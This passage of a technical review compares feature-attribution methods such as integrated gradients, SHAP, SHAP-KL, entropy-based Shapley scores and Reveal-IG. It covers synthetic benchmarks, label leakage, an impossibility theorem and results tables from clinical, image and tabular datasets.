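| Does not react to them | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Their explanation is the old objection to removal tests. The tests replace pixels with black, which is an unseen colour for this network.

The reported correlations are questionable. Applying the usual formula for rank correlation to the ranks that Zhang and colleagues print gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first row and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the second. These values change in the same direction as the reported ones, but the ground truth also differs between the rows. The first row uses positive evidence and the second uses evidence of either sign. The deletion ranking is identical for the two networks, so its better agreement with the F1 ranking can only come from the change in the F1 ranking. Comparing both networks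 with the ranking for evidence of either sign gives correlations of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.40 with the fault and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without it, so only insertion clearly improves. This comparison is rough because the fault may also affect the F1 ranking and because the description of the second network is contradictory about whether the fault was off.

IG's result is easier to interpret. With the fault on, IG ranked first on both insertion and deletion, but only seventh of eight for positive evidence. IG used a black baseline and the tests used a black fill, so both wrongly treated black pixels as missing ones.

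In the white-pixel task, the removal rankings correlated with the ground truth at 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00. This is weak evidence for removal tests in general, because Zhang and colleagues had adapted the tests to count each removal of a white pixel as a success, and the white pixels were the ground truth.

### Patches made to have no effect

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) used a network trained on ImageNet and designed its inputs. They started from an image of random noise and optimised the pixels of two patches. The first patch raises the score of one class, say "goldfish". The second raises the score of another class but must leave the goldfish score unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. The second patch is therefore a null feature for "goldfish", and a faithful attribution map for that class should assign it zero attribution.

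They made 1,000 such images and ran two further tests. In one, they requested an explanation of a class for which the image contained no evidence, to see whether the map still highlighted the only patch. In the other, they used two patches that were each sufficient for the same class, and measured whether the patches' scores rose and fell together from image to image.

| Method | Credit to the null patch (lower is better) | Same patch highlighted for the wrong class (lower is better) | Credit shared by two sufficient patches (higher is better) |
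|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations | 0.047 | 0.759 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| IG | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.310 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.221 |

Khakzar and colleagues describe the first column as the null patch's share of all attribution. A share would normally be at most 1, but DeepSHAP's value is 1.03, so the figures may instead compare the null patch's attribution with the genuine patch's. Either way, lower values are better.

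IBA did well on the null patch, as expected of a method that intervenes on the network. The credit it gave the patch rose from 0.211 in the deepest layer tested to 0.315 in the earliest. The last column confirms that IBA tends to keep only one of two redundant features. Extremal perturbations, which look for a small region that preserves the prediction, did so even more strongly.

The poor results for gradients and IG are harder to judge. A patch can have no effect as a whole even though its individual pixels do. Suppose a network adds x₁ − x₂ to the goldfish score and both pixels go from 0 to 1. The score stays the same, but the network uses both pixels, and IG correctly gives them 1 and −1. The test also ensures only that the patch has no effect compared with noise, and only as far as the optimisation succeeded. Zhang and colleagues object that such generated patches are unlike the training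 images and that nobody knows which parts of them matter.

Whether a feature is null also depends on which other features are available. *Null importance* (2026) points out that a feature can add nothing when all the others are present and still have a nonzero Shapley value, as did all three columns of the three-feature table. Khakzar and colleagues avoid this problem with the two patches by requiring no effect in either combination.

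### Ground truth from a trained network

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the ground truth from a trained network's behaviour. They remove one part of an input at a time and define that part's importance as the change in the network's output. The approach comes from FunnyBirds, whose training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a beak doesn't produce a kind of image that was absent from training. Because the ground truth is based on the network's behaviour, it remains valid even if the network has learned the wrong rule.

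For images, they turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes. IG and DeepLIFT tied for the best overlap with the ground truth, but scored only 0.380 on a scale where 1 means identical maps. LIME came last at 0.293. On a second measure, which checks whether relevant pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones, LIME came first at 0.932 and IG was near chance at 0.510. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute LIME's success on that measure to its superpixels, which separate the bird from the empty background, though LIME didn't find the right parts of the bird.

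The table has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. "Removing" a feature here means lowering its value by one step. The plain gradient scored 0.980 for overlap, far above IG (0.642), the sampling-based KernelSHAP (0.601) and LIME (0.560).

This result is weak evidence about which method is better, because the change in output over one small step is nearly the gradient times the step size. The ground truth therefore has the same weakness under saturation as saliency, and a ground truth based on full removal could easily have favoured IG. Removing one part at a time also has occlusion's problem with redundant parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did not test any information-based methods.

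### How far hand-built networks resemble trained ones

AttributionLab's network has about as many layers and weights as a small trained one, but its detectors are extremely sharp. On the straight line from black to the orange (255, 127, 0), the orange detector stays at 0 until the last 1/382 of the way and then jumps to 1. IG adds up gradients along that line, so an approximation with 100 evenly spaced points could miss most of the jump. Trained networks rarely have to distinguish such similar shades so exactly.

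Lee and colleagues compared hand-built and trained networks directly and showed that attributions can be more accurate on either kind. They built networks by hand for several small tables and trained ordinary networks on the same data. In one task, the weight of each number depended on a category. IG matched the ground truth exactly for the hand-built network but had a mean squared error of 0.084 for the trained ones. The trained networks had not learned the rule perfectly, so some of that error may come from the ground truth rather than from IG.

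The order reversed in a task where one feature could cancel another, just as a normal temperature is no longer reassuring if the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. IG's error was 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for the trained ones, even though the trained networks again fitted the rule less well. In the hand-built network, a cancelled feature pushes a hidden unit to zero, where the gradient vanishes and both features lose their credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so some gradient remains. Tests on a hand-built network can therefore exaggerate how badly a method does on the networks people want to explain.

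## Shapley values measured in information: clinical and simulated data

AttributionLab tested SHAP in its usual form, which divides the model's output among the features. The same formula can instead divide a quantity measured in bits, to show which features bring a prediction based on some of the features closer to the prediction based on all of them, or which features make a prediction uncertain.

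### From probabilities to bits

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, introduced SHAP-KL. Its payoff for a set S of features is

v(S) = −KL(p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y|x_S))

Here p(Y|x) is the predicted distribution over all classes given the whole input, and p(Y|x_S) is the distribution given only the features in S. The payoff is zero when the two match and negative otherwise. A positive score means that a feature moved the partial prediction towards the full one, whichever class that favoured. SHAP-KL produces one list of scores per input, whereas ordinary SHAP produces one for each class.

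Both distributions come from an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, like the one in the 2021 retest of L2X. A faster version, FastSHAP-KL, trains another network to output the scores in one pass. SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes for 2,500 retinal images. FastSHAP-KL took about half a minute, after 2,918 minutes of training.

Watson and colleagues wanted to explain how uncertain a prediction is. One of their payoffs is the entropy that remains when only S is known:

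v(S) = H(Y|x_S)

Their experiments use a variant that is easier to compute, the average entropy of predictions for complete inputs that share the values in S:

v*(S) = E[H(Y|X) | X_S = x_S]

A one-feature example from their appendix shows how the payoffs differ. The feature x is 1 in 80% of rows. The class is 1 with probability 0.75 when x = 1 and 0.5 when x = 0, so the overall probability of class 1 is 0.7. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the change in payoff when x becomes known.

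| Payoff | Score when x = 0 | Score when x = 1 | Average over rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 (SHAP) | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Negative KL divergence (SHAP-KL) | 0.126 bits | 0.009 bits | 0.032 bits |
| Remaining entropy, v | 0.119 bits | −0.070 bits | −0.032 bits |
| Average entropy of complete inputs, v* | 0.151 bits | −0.038 bits | 0 bits |

Learning that x = 0 moves the prediction far, from 0.7 to 0.5, but also makes the class harder to guess. SHAP-KL measures the size of the move, and the entropy payoffs measure the added uncertainty. SHAP-KL and v both average to the mutual information of 0.032 bits, apart from the sign, but they can rank individual rows quite differently.

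An informative feature can have zero gain on a single input. In another of Watson and colleagues' examples, a feature raises the probability of a class from 0.4 to 0.6 when added first, and the full prediction is 0.5. Since 0.5 is equally far from both, the feature's gain under SHAP-KL is zero. They proved that if the gain from adding a feature to a given set is zero on every input, the feature adds no information to that set.

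### How knowing the label hides evidence

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and IG explain one class at a time, so someone testing them must pick a class. Picking the true label causes what Jethani and colleagues call label leakage. Features that count against the label get low scores, so a tester who keeps only the top features removes them. The remaining features can then predict the label better than the whole input.

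They illustrate this with a hospital discharge summary that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full summary might imply a 55% chance of readmission. If the explanation leaves out the word "denies", the patient appears to have chest pain, and the chance of readmission might seem to be 80%. These percentages are hypothetical, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce in a small model.

The proof uses a random number x₁ between 0 and 1 and a constant x₂ = 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2. Suppose x₁ = 0.1, so the probability is 0.3. If the label is 1, the method shows only the uninformative x₂, and the predicted probability of the label rises to 0.5. If the label is 0, the method shows only x₁, and the predicted probability of the label is 0.7, its true probability. Averaged over all inputs, the log probability of the label is −0.79 bits with one feature chosen this way and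 −0.94 bits with both features.

Unlike L2X's code, this leak can occur even if the predictor hasn't learned what each selection means, because the method gives it only favourable evidence.

Explaining the model's predicted class instead of the true label removes the advantage on average, because the ranking then depends only on the input, and no processing of the input can add information about the label. Individual predictions can still look too certain. In a second example, one class has a probability of 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and 0.5 otherwise. On the input (1, 1), showing only x₁ suggests a probability of 0.75, because x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Showing only x₂ gives the correct 0.5, and a method that minimises the KL divergence would choose x₂.

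However, minimising the divergence doesn't prevent encoding. If only one feature can be shown in the same example, the best choice for (1, 0) is x₂ = 0, which suggests a probability of 0.9 because x₁ is 1 in 80% of rows. No other input has this best choice, so anyone who knew the rule could tell that the true probability was 1. This meets Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding.

### Ten methods on heart traces, retinas and hospital notes

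Jethani and colleagues compared methods using inclusion curves. They kept the top n% of features in each test input, masked the rest, and recorded the evaluator's average log probability for the true label. Each method's score is the area under this curve as n goes from 0 to 100 (iAUC). The score is negative, and values nearer zero are better. The insertion curves described earlier use the original model, which may give unreliable outputs on masked inputs, whereas the evaluator was trained on them.

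The three datasets were:

- 21,430 ten-second heart traces, for detecting right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal. The features were segments of 0.08 seconds.
- 88,702 retinal photographs, for grading diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale. The removal methods worked on squares of 32 by 32 pixels.
- 5,926 hospital discharge summaries, for predicting readmission within 30 days. The features were tokens.

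When the class-dependent methods explained the true label, many of them beat the full input on all three datasets using a subset of its features. Evaluator error could explain part of this, since the evaluator has to handle an enormous number of subsets. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL indicate the size of that error, because they don't receive the label and can't truly beat the full input on average. They rose slightly above it in two cases, but by less than the class-dependent methods did, so leakage seems to explain most of the excess.

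The main comparison used the predicted class. The score in the last row is the best possible when every input is assigned the same probabilities. It is calculated from the class frequencies with natural logarithms.

| Method | Heart traces | Retinal images | Hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | −0.068 | −1.879 | Failed to train |
| SHAP-KL | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
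| Grad-CAM | −0.069 | −1.988 | Not applicable |
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| LIME | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
| SHAP-S | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| IG | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| Same guess for every input | −0.27 | −1.61 | −0.69 |

REAL-X, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL are the information methods. On the heart traces, REAL-X came first, but its 95% confidence interval was almost the same as Grad-CAM's. On the retinal images, FastSHAP-KL came first, followed by IG, which was second to last on the heart traces. REAL-X and Grad-CAM came last on these images. On the notes, LIME and SHAP-S led, but the best and worst methods differed by only 0.021, and SHAP-KL's interval overlapped with those of LIME and SHAP-S.

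On the retinal images, five of the ten methods did worse than giving every grade a 20% chance. The test images were evenly divided among the five grades, but 73.5% of the full dataset showed healthy eyes. An evaluator trained on that mixture will tend to predict "healthy" when it sees few features, which is wrong for four-fifths of the test images. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how quickly each method's top features overcome this tendency.

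Comparing SHAP-KL with SHAP-S is the fairest test of the information payoff, because both use the same kind of evaluator and the same Shapley formula, but SHAP-S takes the probability of one class as its payoff. SHAP-KL was clearly better on the heart traces. It was slightly ahead on the retinal images and slightly behind on the notes, but both differences were within the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461. FastSHAP-KL also beat FastSHAP on the heart traces and, by a wide margin, on the retinal images, but not on the notes. The information payoff evidently helps on some data but doesn't guarantee a better score.

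In theory, the information methods should have an advantage. Jethani and colleagues proved that, for methods without access to the true label, the best possible ranking minimises the KL divergence between the prediction from all features and the prediction from the top n% of features, averaged over n. None of the tested methods minimises exactly this quantity. Shapley values average over all subsets, whereas an inclusion curve uses only the nested subsets that one ranking produces. REAL-X selects one small set of features instead of producing a ranking that works for every n.

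Even a perfect optimiser can't always find one ranking that gives the best subset of every size. Suppose x₁ and x₂ together predict the label perfectly but are weak alone, while x₃ alone is nearly perfect. The best single feature is x₃, and the best pair is x₁ and x₂, but a ranking that puts x₃ first can't have x₁ and x₂ as its top two.

### Predictive features and used features

An inclusion curve measures how well the chosen features predict the label. Once a method has ranked the features, the original model has no further part in the score. The three-feature model f = X₁ − X₂, which ignores X₃, shows why this matters. With the signal S as the label and a perfect evaluator, the possible rankings score as follows:

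| Ranking | Log probability with 0, 1, 2 and 3 features, in bits | iAUC |
|---|---|---|
| X₃ first | −1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.17 |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | −1, −0.5, 0, 0 | −0.33 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.50 |

The ranking that starts with the unused feature gets the best score, ahead of both faithful rankings. SHAP-KL also wrongly ranks the unused feature first, because its scores average to the 0.33, 0.08 and 0.58 bits calculated earlier for this table.

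Jethani and colleagues recommend inclusion curves for choosing an attribution method for a fixed model. They checked that the evaluator was as accurate as the original model on complete inputs, with AUROCs of 0.997 for both on the heart traces, 0.951 against 0.947 on the retinal images, and 0.774 against 0.775 on the notes. But two equally accurate models can use different features, as the example of X₁ − X₂ and X₃ shows. The curves are better suited to finding what in a heart trace predicts a disease, where the model is only a means of studying the data.

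Recent work on malware detection gives a simple formula for this kind of undeserved credit. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, consider a detector that uses one property of a file, B, and ignores a related property, R. If the detector's output is g(B), conditional SHAP gives R a score of

φ_R = ½ × (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

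So R gets credit whenever its value changes what we expect B to be. If R occurs with suspicious values of B in one set of files and with harmless values in another, its score changes sign between the two sets even though the detector is the same. SHAP-KL also conditions on the known features, and the same derivation gives R half of the reduction in KL divergence that R achieves alone.

### Which features make a prediction uncertain

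The entropy scores of Watson and colleagues can detect features that affect only the uncertainty of an outcome, which ordinary SHAP can miss. Suppose X and Z are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome has a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best single prediction is X, so SHAP gives X all the credit and Z none, even though Z determines how far the outcome is likely to fall from that prediction. With the payoff v*, Z gets all the credit instead, because the entropy of a normal distribution depends on its standard deviation and not on its mean.

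To compute the scores for a classifier, one takes the entropy of its predicted probabilities,

h(x) = −Σ f_y(x) log f_y(x)

and runs ordinary SHAP software on h instead of f. The practical advantage is that this requires neither an evaluator nor true labels. It also changes how the scores treat unused features. If f ignores a feature, h ignores it too, and marginal SHAP gives it zero.

A feature can still score zero when the classifier relies on it heavily. A classifier that is always certain has zero entropy for every input, so all its features score zero.

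Watson and colleagues' most informative experiment uses simulated data with ten independent features, in which X₆ to X₁₀ determine the mean of the outcome and X₁ to X₅ determine its spread. They trained one model on 2,000 rows to predict the mean and another to predict the size of the first model's errors, then computed Shapley values for both. For each group of five features, the table gives the range of widths of the intervals that should contain 90% of each feature's Shapley values.

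| Features | Width for the model of the mean | Width for the model of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ to X₅, which set the spread | 0.16 to 0.27 | 0.53 to 1.50 |
| X₆ to X₁₀, which set the mean | 3.57 to 8.72 | 0.10 to 0.18 |

The two groups of features separate cleanly in both models. The small scores of the irrelevant features may be faithful to the model, since a model trained on noisy data can use such features a little. Between 89.5% and 90.4% of new scores fell inside the intervals, close to the 90% target. This confirms that the intervals were the right width, but not that the scores were right.

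In a harder version with 5,000 rows, they deleted up to half of the values and ranked the features by how much they affected the spread. With half the values missing, the AUROC for ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones was 0.682. Both versions are easier than most real tables because their features are independent, so one feature's effect can't be attributed to a correlated feature.

A separate simulation varied the correlations between four features, for which the exact scores could be calculated. No method of filling in missing features was best in every case, but methods that accounted for correlations generally did better as the correlations grew.

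They also tested whether the scores could identify a column with added noise. They trained a classifier on each of four public datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals and sonar signals), then added a little noise to one randomly chosen column of the test data. The noisy column received large positive or negative scores in each case, but they judged this from plots and gave no error rate. They also judged their maps of handwritten digits by eye. In one map, the upper loop of a 9 reduced the model's uncertainty about whether the digit was a 4 or a 9.

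### Forecasts with several outputs

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) extends these information payoffs to the inputs of language models. Its method calculates the prediction for each partial input by averaging the predictions for fuller ones, which guarantees that adding a part never loses information on average.

Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, turn to forecasts with several outputs, such as the temperature at each hour of the next day. A feature may affect the uncertainty of each hour, or only how closely the hours move together. Their method separates these effects by using a different entropy for each score:

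| Score | What it explains |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Uncertainty about each output by itself |
| Sequential | Uncertainty about each output once the earlier ones are known |
| Joint | Uncertainty about all the outputs together |
| Cross-component | Strength of the dependence between outputs |

The sequential scores add up to the joint score. Subtracting the joint score from the sum of the marginal scores gives the cross-component score.

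Koenen and colleagues tested this on a simulated forecast with four features and four outputs. One feature, x₄, changed only the correlation between outputs, so its marginal scores were all zero. But on an input where neighbouring outputs had a correlation of about 0.92, x₄ had the largest negative effect on the sequential scores. For two normally distributed outputs, a correlation of that size lowers the joint entropy by about 1.35 bits without changing the entropy of either output alone.

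They then compared two forecasters of electricity demand. DeepAR, a recurrent network trained on the data, and Chronos, a pretrained model used without further training, had almost the same mean absolute error (0.127 and 0.13). Chronos had a much larger cross-component share, which suggests that its forecasts contain more dependence between time periods. The size of the difference is uncertain because two methods of estimating entropy from samples gave quite different results for Chronos.

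Entropy-based uncertainty scores can differ greatly from ordinary attributions, as in a forecast of bicycle rentals. Whether a day was a working day strongly affected the predicted number of rentals but had little effect on the joint uncertainty. The temperature and humidity at six in the morning showed the opposite pattern. Someone who used the uncertainty scores to choose which inputs to drop might discard the working-day column, and the predicted rentals would become less accurate.

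## Limits of integrated gradients and SHAP, and a version of IG that reveals information gradually

SHAP and IG scores are complete, meaning they add up to the change in output from a reference, so an attribution is easy to read as a division of the prediction among the features. But Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, despite being complete, SHAP and IG can do no better than guessing at how the output would change if a feature changed slightly.

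### The theorem

The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model.

Take an input x and a small neighbourhood around it. A user wants to know whether raising feature i within that neighbourhood raises or lowers the output. The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it, which may include a coin toss. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers "raises" when that is true, and specificity is the probability that it answers "lowers" when that is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. If the method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich enough, then for every rule

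sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the attribution already reaches 1. "Rich enough" roughly means that the class contains functions that can bend sharply in a small region, a condition neural networks easily meet. For linear models, which don't meet it, IG can be used to answer the question, because dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and its baseline gives the feature's coefficient.

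### Two functions with the same score

The idea of the proof fits in one dimension. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the input be 0.5, and compare two models:

- f(x) = x.
- g(x) = x everywhere except between 0.4 and 0.6. There it climbs from 0.4 to 0.55 at x = 0.45, falls to 0.45 at x = 0.55, and climbs back to 0.6.

Both models return 0.5 at the input and 0 at a baseline of 0, so IG gives both a score of 0.5. Their average output is also 0.5, so SHAP gives both a score of 0. But raising x to 0.55 raises f to 0.55 and lowers g to 0.45. A rule based only on the score must predict "raises" with the same probability p for both models, so its sensitivity is p and its specificity is 1 − p.

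The same construction works for other slopes and other data. One chooses the function's behaviour near the input, then adjusts the function further away until the score is the same. For several features, one builds such a function for each and adds them together. By linearity, each feature's score for the sum is the total of its scores for the separate functions. Completeness then determines those scores, provided that each function's score goes entirely to the feature it uses. Marginal SHAP and IG meet this condition, but conditional SHAP can assign credit to unused features that are correlated with the one used, so the proof covers only the marginal version of SHAP.

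The plain gradient differs between f and g, at 1 for f and −1 for g, but it is reliable only for small steps. Raising x to 0.7 raises g as well, despite the negative gradient.

### How trained models compare with the worst case

The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but it leaves open whether ordinary training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, using two practical tasks. The first was algorithmic recourse, where a person rejected by a model wants to know which way to change a feature. The second was detecting spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the output depends on a feature that should be irrelevant.

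IG and SHAP were near chance in most cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better. The tables were easier than the images, plausibly because a network trained on a small table is closer to linear around each input, so its average behaviour is a better guide to its local behaviour.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example above, one extra evaluation at 0.55 is enough, without any attribution method.

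A more recent test, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), compared SHAP, IG and two simpler scores with the effects of intervening directly on features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder had extracted these features from the model's activations. Most of the associations between the scores and the effects disappeared after statistical correction. Closer agreement between the attribution methods also did not mean closer agreement with the causal effects, so agreement between SHAP and IG is poor evidence that either is right. The scores recovered an inserted sentiment signal well above chance but failed to locate deletions.

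### What a single explanation reveals about the whole model

Gradients work poorly for questions about more than the immediate neighbourhood of an input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They take all the functions that agree with the model's prediction at x, then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set is less complex than the first, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

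The gradient is never informative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. A tiny wiggle at x can give any function in the class any gradient there without changing its values at the other points under study. The gradient is also uninformative for functions that are linear apart from small wiggles, and SHAP is uninformative for the class of all decision trees. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, for example that the functions have low gradients and curvature, or, for SHAP, that the trees are shallow. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region instead of at one point.

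This is a demanding standard. The gradient at x correctly describes the model at x, even if it doesn't narrow down how the model behaves elsewhere. But someone who wants to audit a complex model from one explanation per decision needs that broader knowledge.

SHAP does better at identifying which features a model uses at all. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) first give an example in which it misses one. The data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the output visibly varies with feature 1, yet the marginal SHAP score of feature 1 is zero at every point of the ring. This happens because marginal SHAP also evaluates the model off the ring, where they chose the model's values so that the contributions cancel.

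To fix this, they shuffle each column of the table independently before computing the scores. They prove that a feature's score is then zero on every possible row exactly when the model ignores that feature on those rows. A small average absolute score also guarantees that dropping the feature has little effect on the shuffled data. The guarantee extends to KernelSHAP, the usual sampling method, however badly it approximates the true Shapley values. For f = X₁ − X₂, the average absolute scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as they should be.

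### Which information scores the theorem covers

Most information scores are neither complete for the model's output nor linear. For instance, doubling a model's output doubles its IG scores but leaves the mutual information between a feature and the output unchanged.

| Score | What the scores add up to | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| IG, marginal SHAP | Change in the output | Yes |
| NIB, which is IG on a hidden layer | Change in the image-text match | Yes, for changes to the hidden activations |
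| Marginal SHAP run on the entropy of the prediction | Change in that entropy | Yes, for how the entropy changes near the input |
| SHAP-KL | Change in KL divergence | No, it isn't linear in the model |
| Single-feature or conditional mutual information | Nothing in general | No |
| L2X, REAL-X, IBA | Nothing in general | No |

The second and third rows assume that the function being explained can bend as freely as f.

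A method isn't shown to be faithful just because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't apply to random scores either, because they are neither complete nor linear. *Prospector Heads* (2024), a method for explaining large models, deliberately avoids both properties in response to the theorem, but it still needs separate evidence that its scores are right.

Mutual information is worse than IG or SHAP on the theorem's own question. For the models x and 1 − x at the input 0.8, IG with a zero baseline gives 0.8 and −0.8, and SHAP gives 0.3 and −0.3, so both reveal the direction. The mutual information between the feature and the output is the same for both models, because each model's output can be recovered from the other's. A user who sees only that number has to guess the direction, even for a straight line. IBA's scores have no sign either.

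Information about the true label does even worse by the standard of Günther and colleagues. They call an explanation trivial if it depends only on the data, because it can't rule out any candidate model.

### Revealing each feature gradually

Many variants of IG replace the straight line between baseline and input with another path. For example, in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a path that adds the coarse structure of an image before the fine detail. They state that their path is optimal for reconstructing the image, but that this doesn't establish faithfulness. Changing the path also doesn't avoid the problem in the theorem. If a model adds up one function gᵢ per feature, the score of feature i is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ) on every path, so f and g above stay indistinguishable.

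Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, change more than the path. In their method, Reveal-IG, every point on the path is a probability distribution over inputs. Each feature begins as a random draw from roughly its distribution in the data and narrows until it is nearly fixed at its observed value. The method follows the model's expected output along the way,

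G = E[f(z)], with z drawn from the current distribution

and gives feature i the part of the change in G that comes from narrowing its own distribution:

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂θᵢ)(dθᵢ/dt) dt

where θᵢ stands for the settings of feature i's distribution and t runs from 0 to 1.

In a table, the chance of drawing the value v for feature i is proportional to

p(v) × exp(−(v − xᵢ)²/τᵢ)

where p(v) is how common v is in the data. A high temperature τᵢ leaves the distribution almost as it is in the data, and a low one concentrates it around xᵢ. Reveal-IG lowers each temperature so that the feature's entropy falls steadily from 99% to 5% of its original value. For a fair bit whose observed value is 1, the chance of drawing a 1 is 0.56 at the start, 0.88 halfway and 0.994 at the end. Each feature has its own temperature, because otherwise features with little entropy would settle sooner than the others.

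The entropy controls only the schedule, so the scores are in units of the model's output, not bits. For the last row of the three-feature table, (2, 1, 1), they are about (0.94, −0.44, 0), close to the marginal SHAP scores of (1, −0.5, 0). The copy X₃ scores 0 because the model ignores it and Reveal-IG draws each feature independently.

Reveal-IG scores add up to the change in the expected output, which differs slightly from the change in the output, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The counterexample still works because, by symmetry, the expected output of both f and g is 0.5 at every stage, so Reveal-IG gives both a score of zero.

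Reveal-IG reduces the influence of distant parts of the model. Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in a function around the baseline while keeping the input fixed. The IG scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the line between the baseline and the input, even though it was far from the input. The Reveal-IG scores changed less, because averaging over a wide area dilutes the bump's effect.

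### Reveal-IG on photographs

For images, each colour value has a normal distribution whose mean moves from the dataset average to the observed value and whose standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25. Murphy and Shrestha tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used a blurred image as the fill for insertion and deletion. The first two columns below give the insertion area minus the deletion area for a ResNet-50, with 95% confidence intervals. The third column gives the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline. Higher values are better in all three columns.

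| Method | Pixels ranked by size of score | Ranked by positive score | Share inside object | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.234 ± 0.009 | 0.596 ± 0.015 | 0.080 ± 0.004 |
| Blur-IG | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.004 | 0.566 ± 0.017 | 0.003 ± 0.004 |
| Integrated decision gradients | 0.177 ± 0.008 | 0.100 ± 0.006 | 0.614 ± 0.016 | 0.021 ± 0.004 |
| Guided IG | 0.133 ± 0.007 | 0.104 ± 0.005 | 0.579 ± 0.016 | 0.036 ± 0.004 |
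| IG | 0.080 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.005 | 0.518 ± 0.018 | 0.020 ± 0.004 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.567 ± 0.016 | −0.001 ± 0.004 |

Blur-IG, integrated decision gradients and Guided IG are variants of IG that change its path or weighting. Reveal-IG's clear advantage is on the two measures that depend on the sign of the scores. On a vision transformer, it again led on these measures by a wide margin, with 0.495 ± 0.015 for positive scores against 0.269 ± 0.010 for Blur-IG.

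The Sensitivity-n result is a large lead on a test where every method did badly, since a correlation of 0.08 is barely above zero.

Much of the lead also comes from the noise left at the end of the path. When Murphy and Shrestha cut the final standard deviation from 0.25 to 1/256, so that the path ended almost exactly at the photograph, Sensitivity-n fell to 0.035, the same as for Guided IG, and the result for positive scores fell to 0.124 ± 0.006, only a little above Guided IG's. They had chosen 0.25 because it did best overall on the same photographs they used for the comparison. SmoothGrad also averages over noise and did badly on both signed measures, so noise alone can't explain the result.

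### Reveal-IG on three tables

Murphy and Shrestha trained a small network on each of three tabular datasets, Bike Sharing (hourly rentals), California Housing (house prices) and Wine Quality (ratings), and explained 1,000 test rows. Their directional test starts with the features hidden and reveals them from the highest score to the lowest, then repeats this in the opposite order. If the signs of the scores are right, the first order should give higher predictions than the second. The test measures the area between the two prediction curves.

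| Method | Bike Sharing | California Housing | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.01 ± 0.04 | 2.35 ± 0.08 | 1.51 ± 0.07 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 2.18 ± 0.09 | 1.44 ± 0.07 |
| IG | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 2.23 ± 0.08 | 1.37 ± 0.07 |
| Ablation | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 2.04 ± 0.09 | 1.22 ± 0.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 ± 0.05 | −0.39 ± 0.04 | −0.66 ± 0.07 |
| LIME | 0.08 ± 0.04 | −0.68 ± 0.04 | −0.66 ± 0.06 |

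Ablation replaces one feature at a time with random values from the data. KernelSHAP ranked first on every table, although its interval overlapped Reveal-IG's each time.

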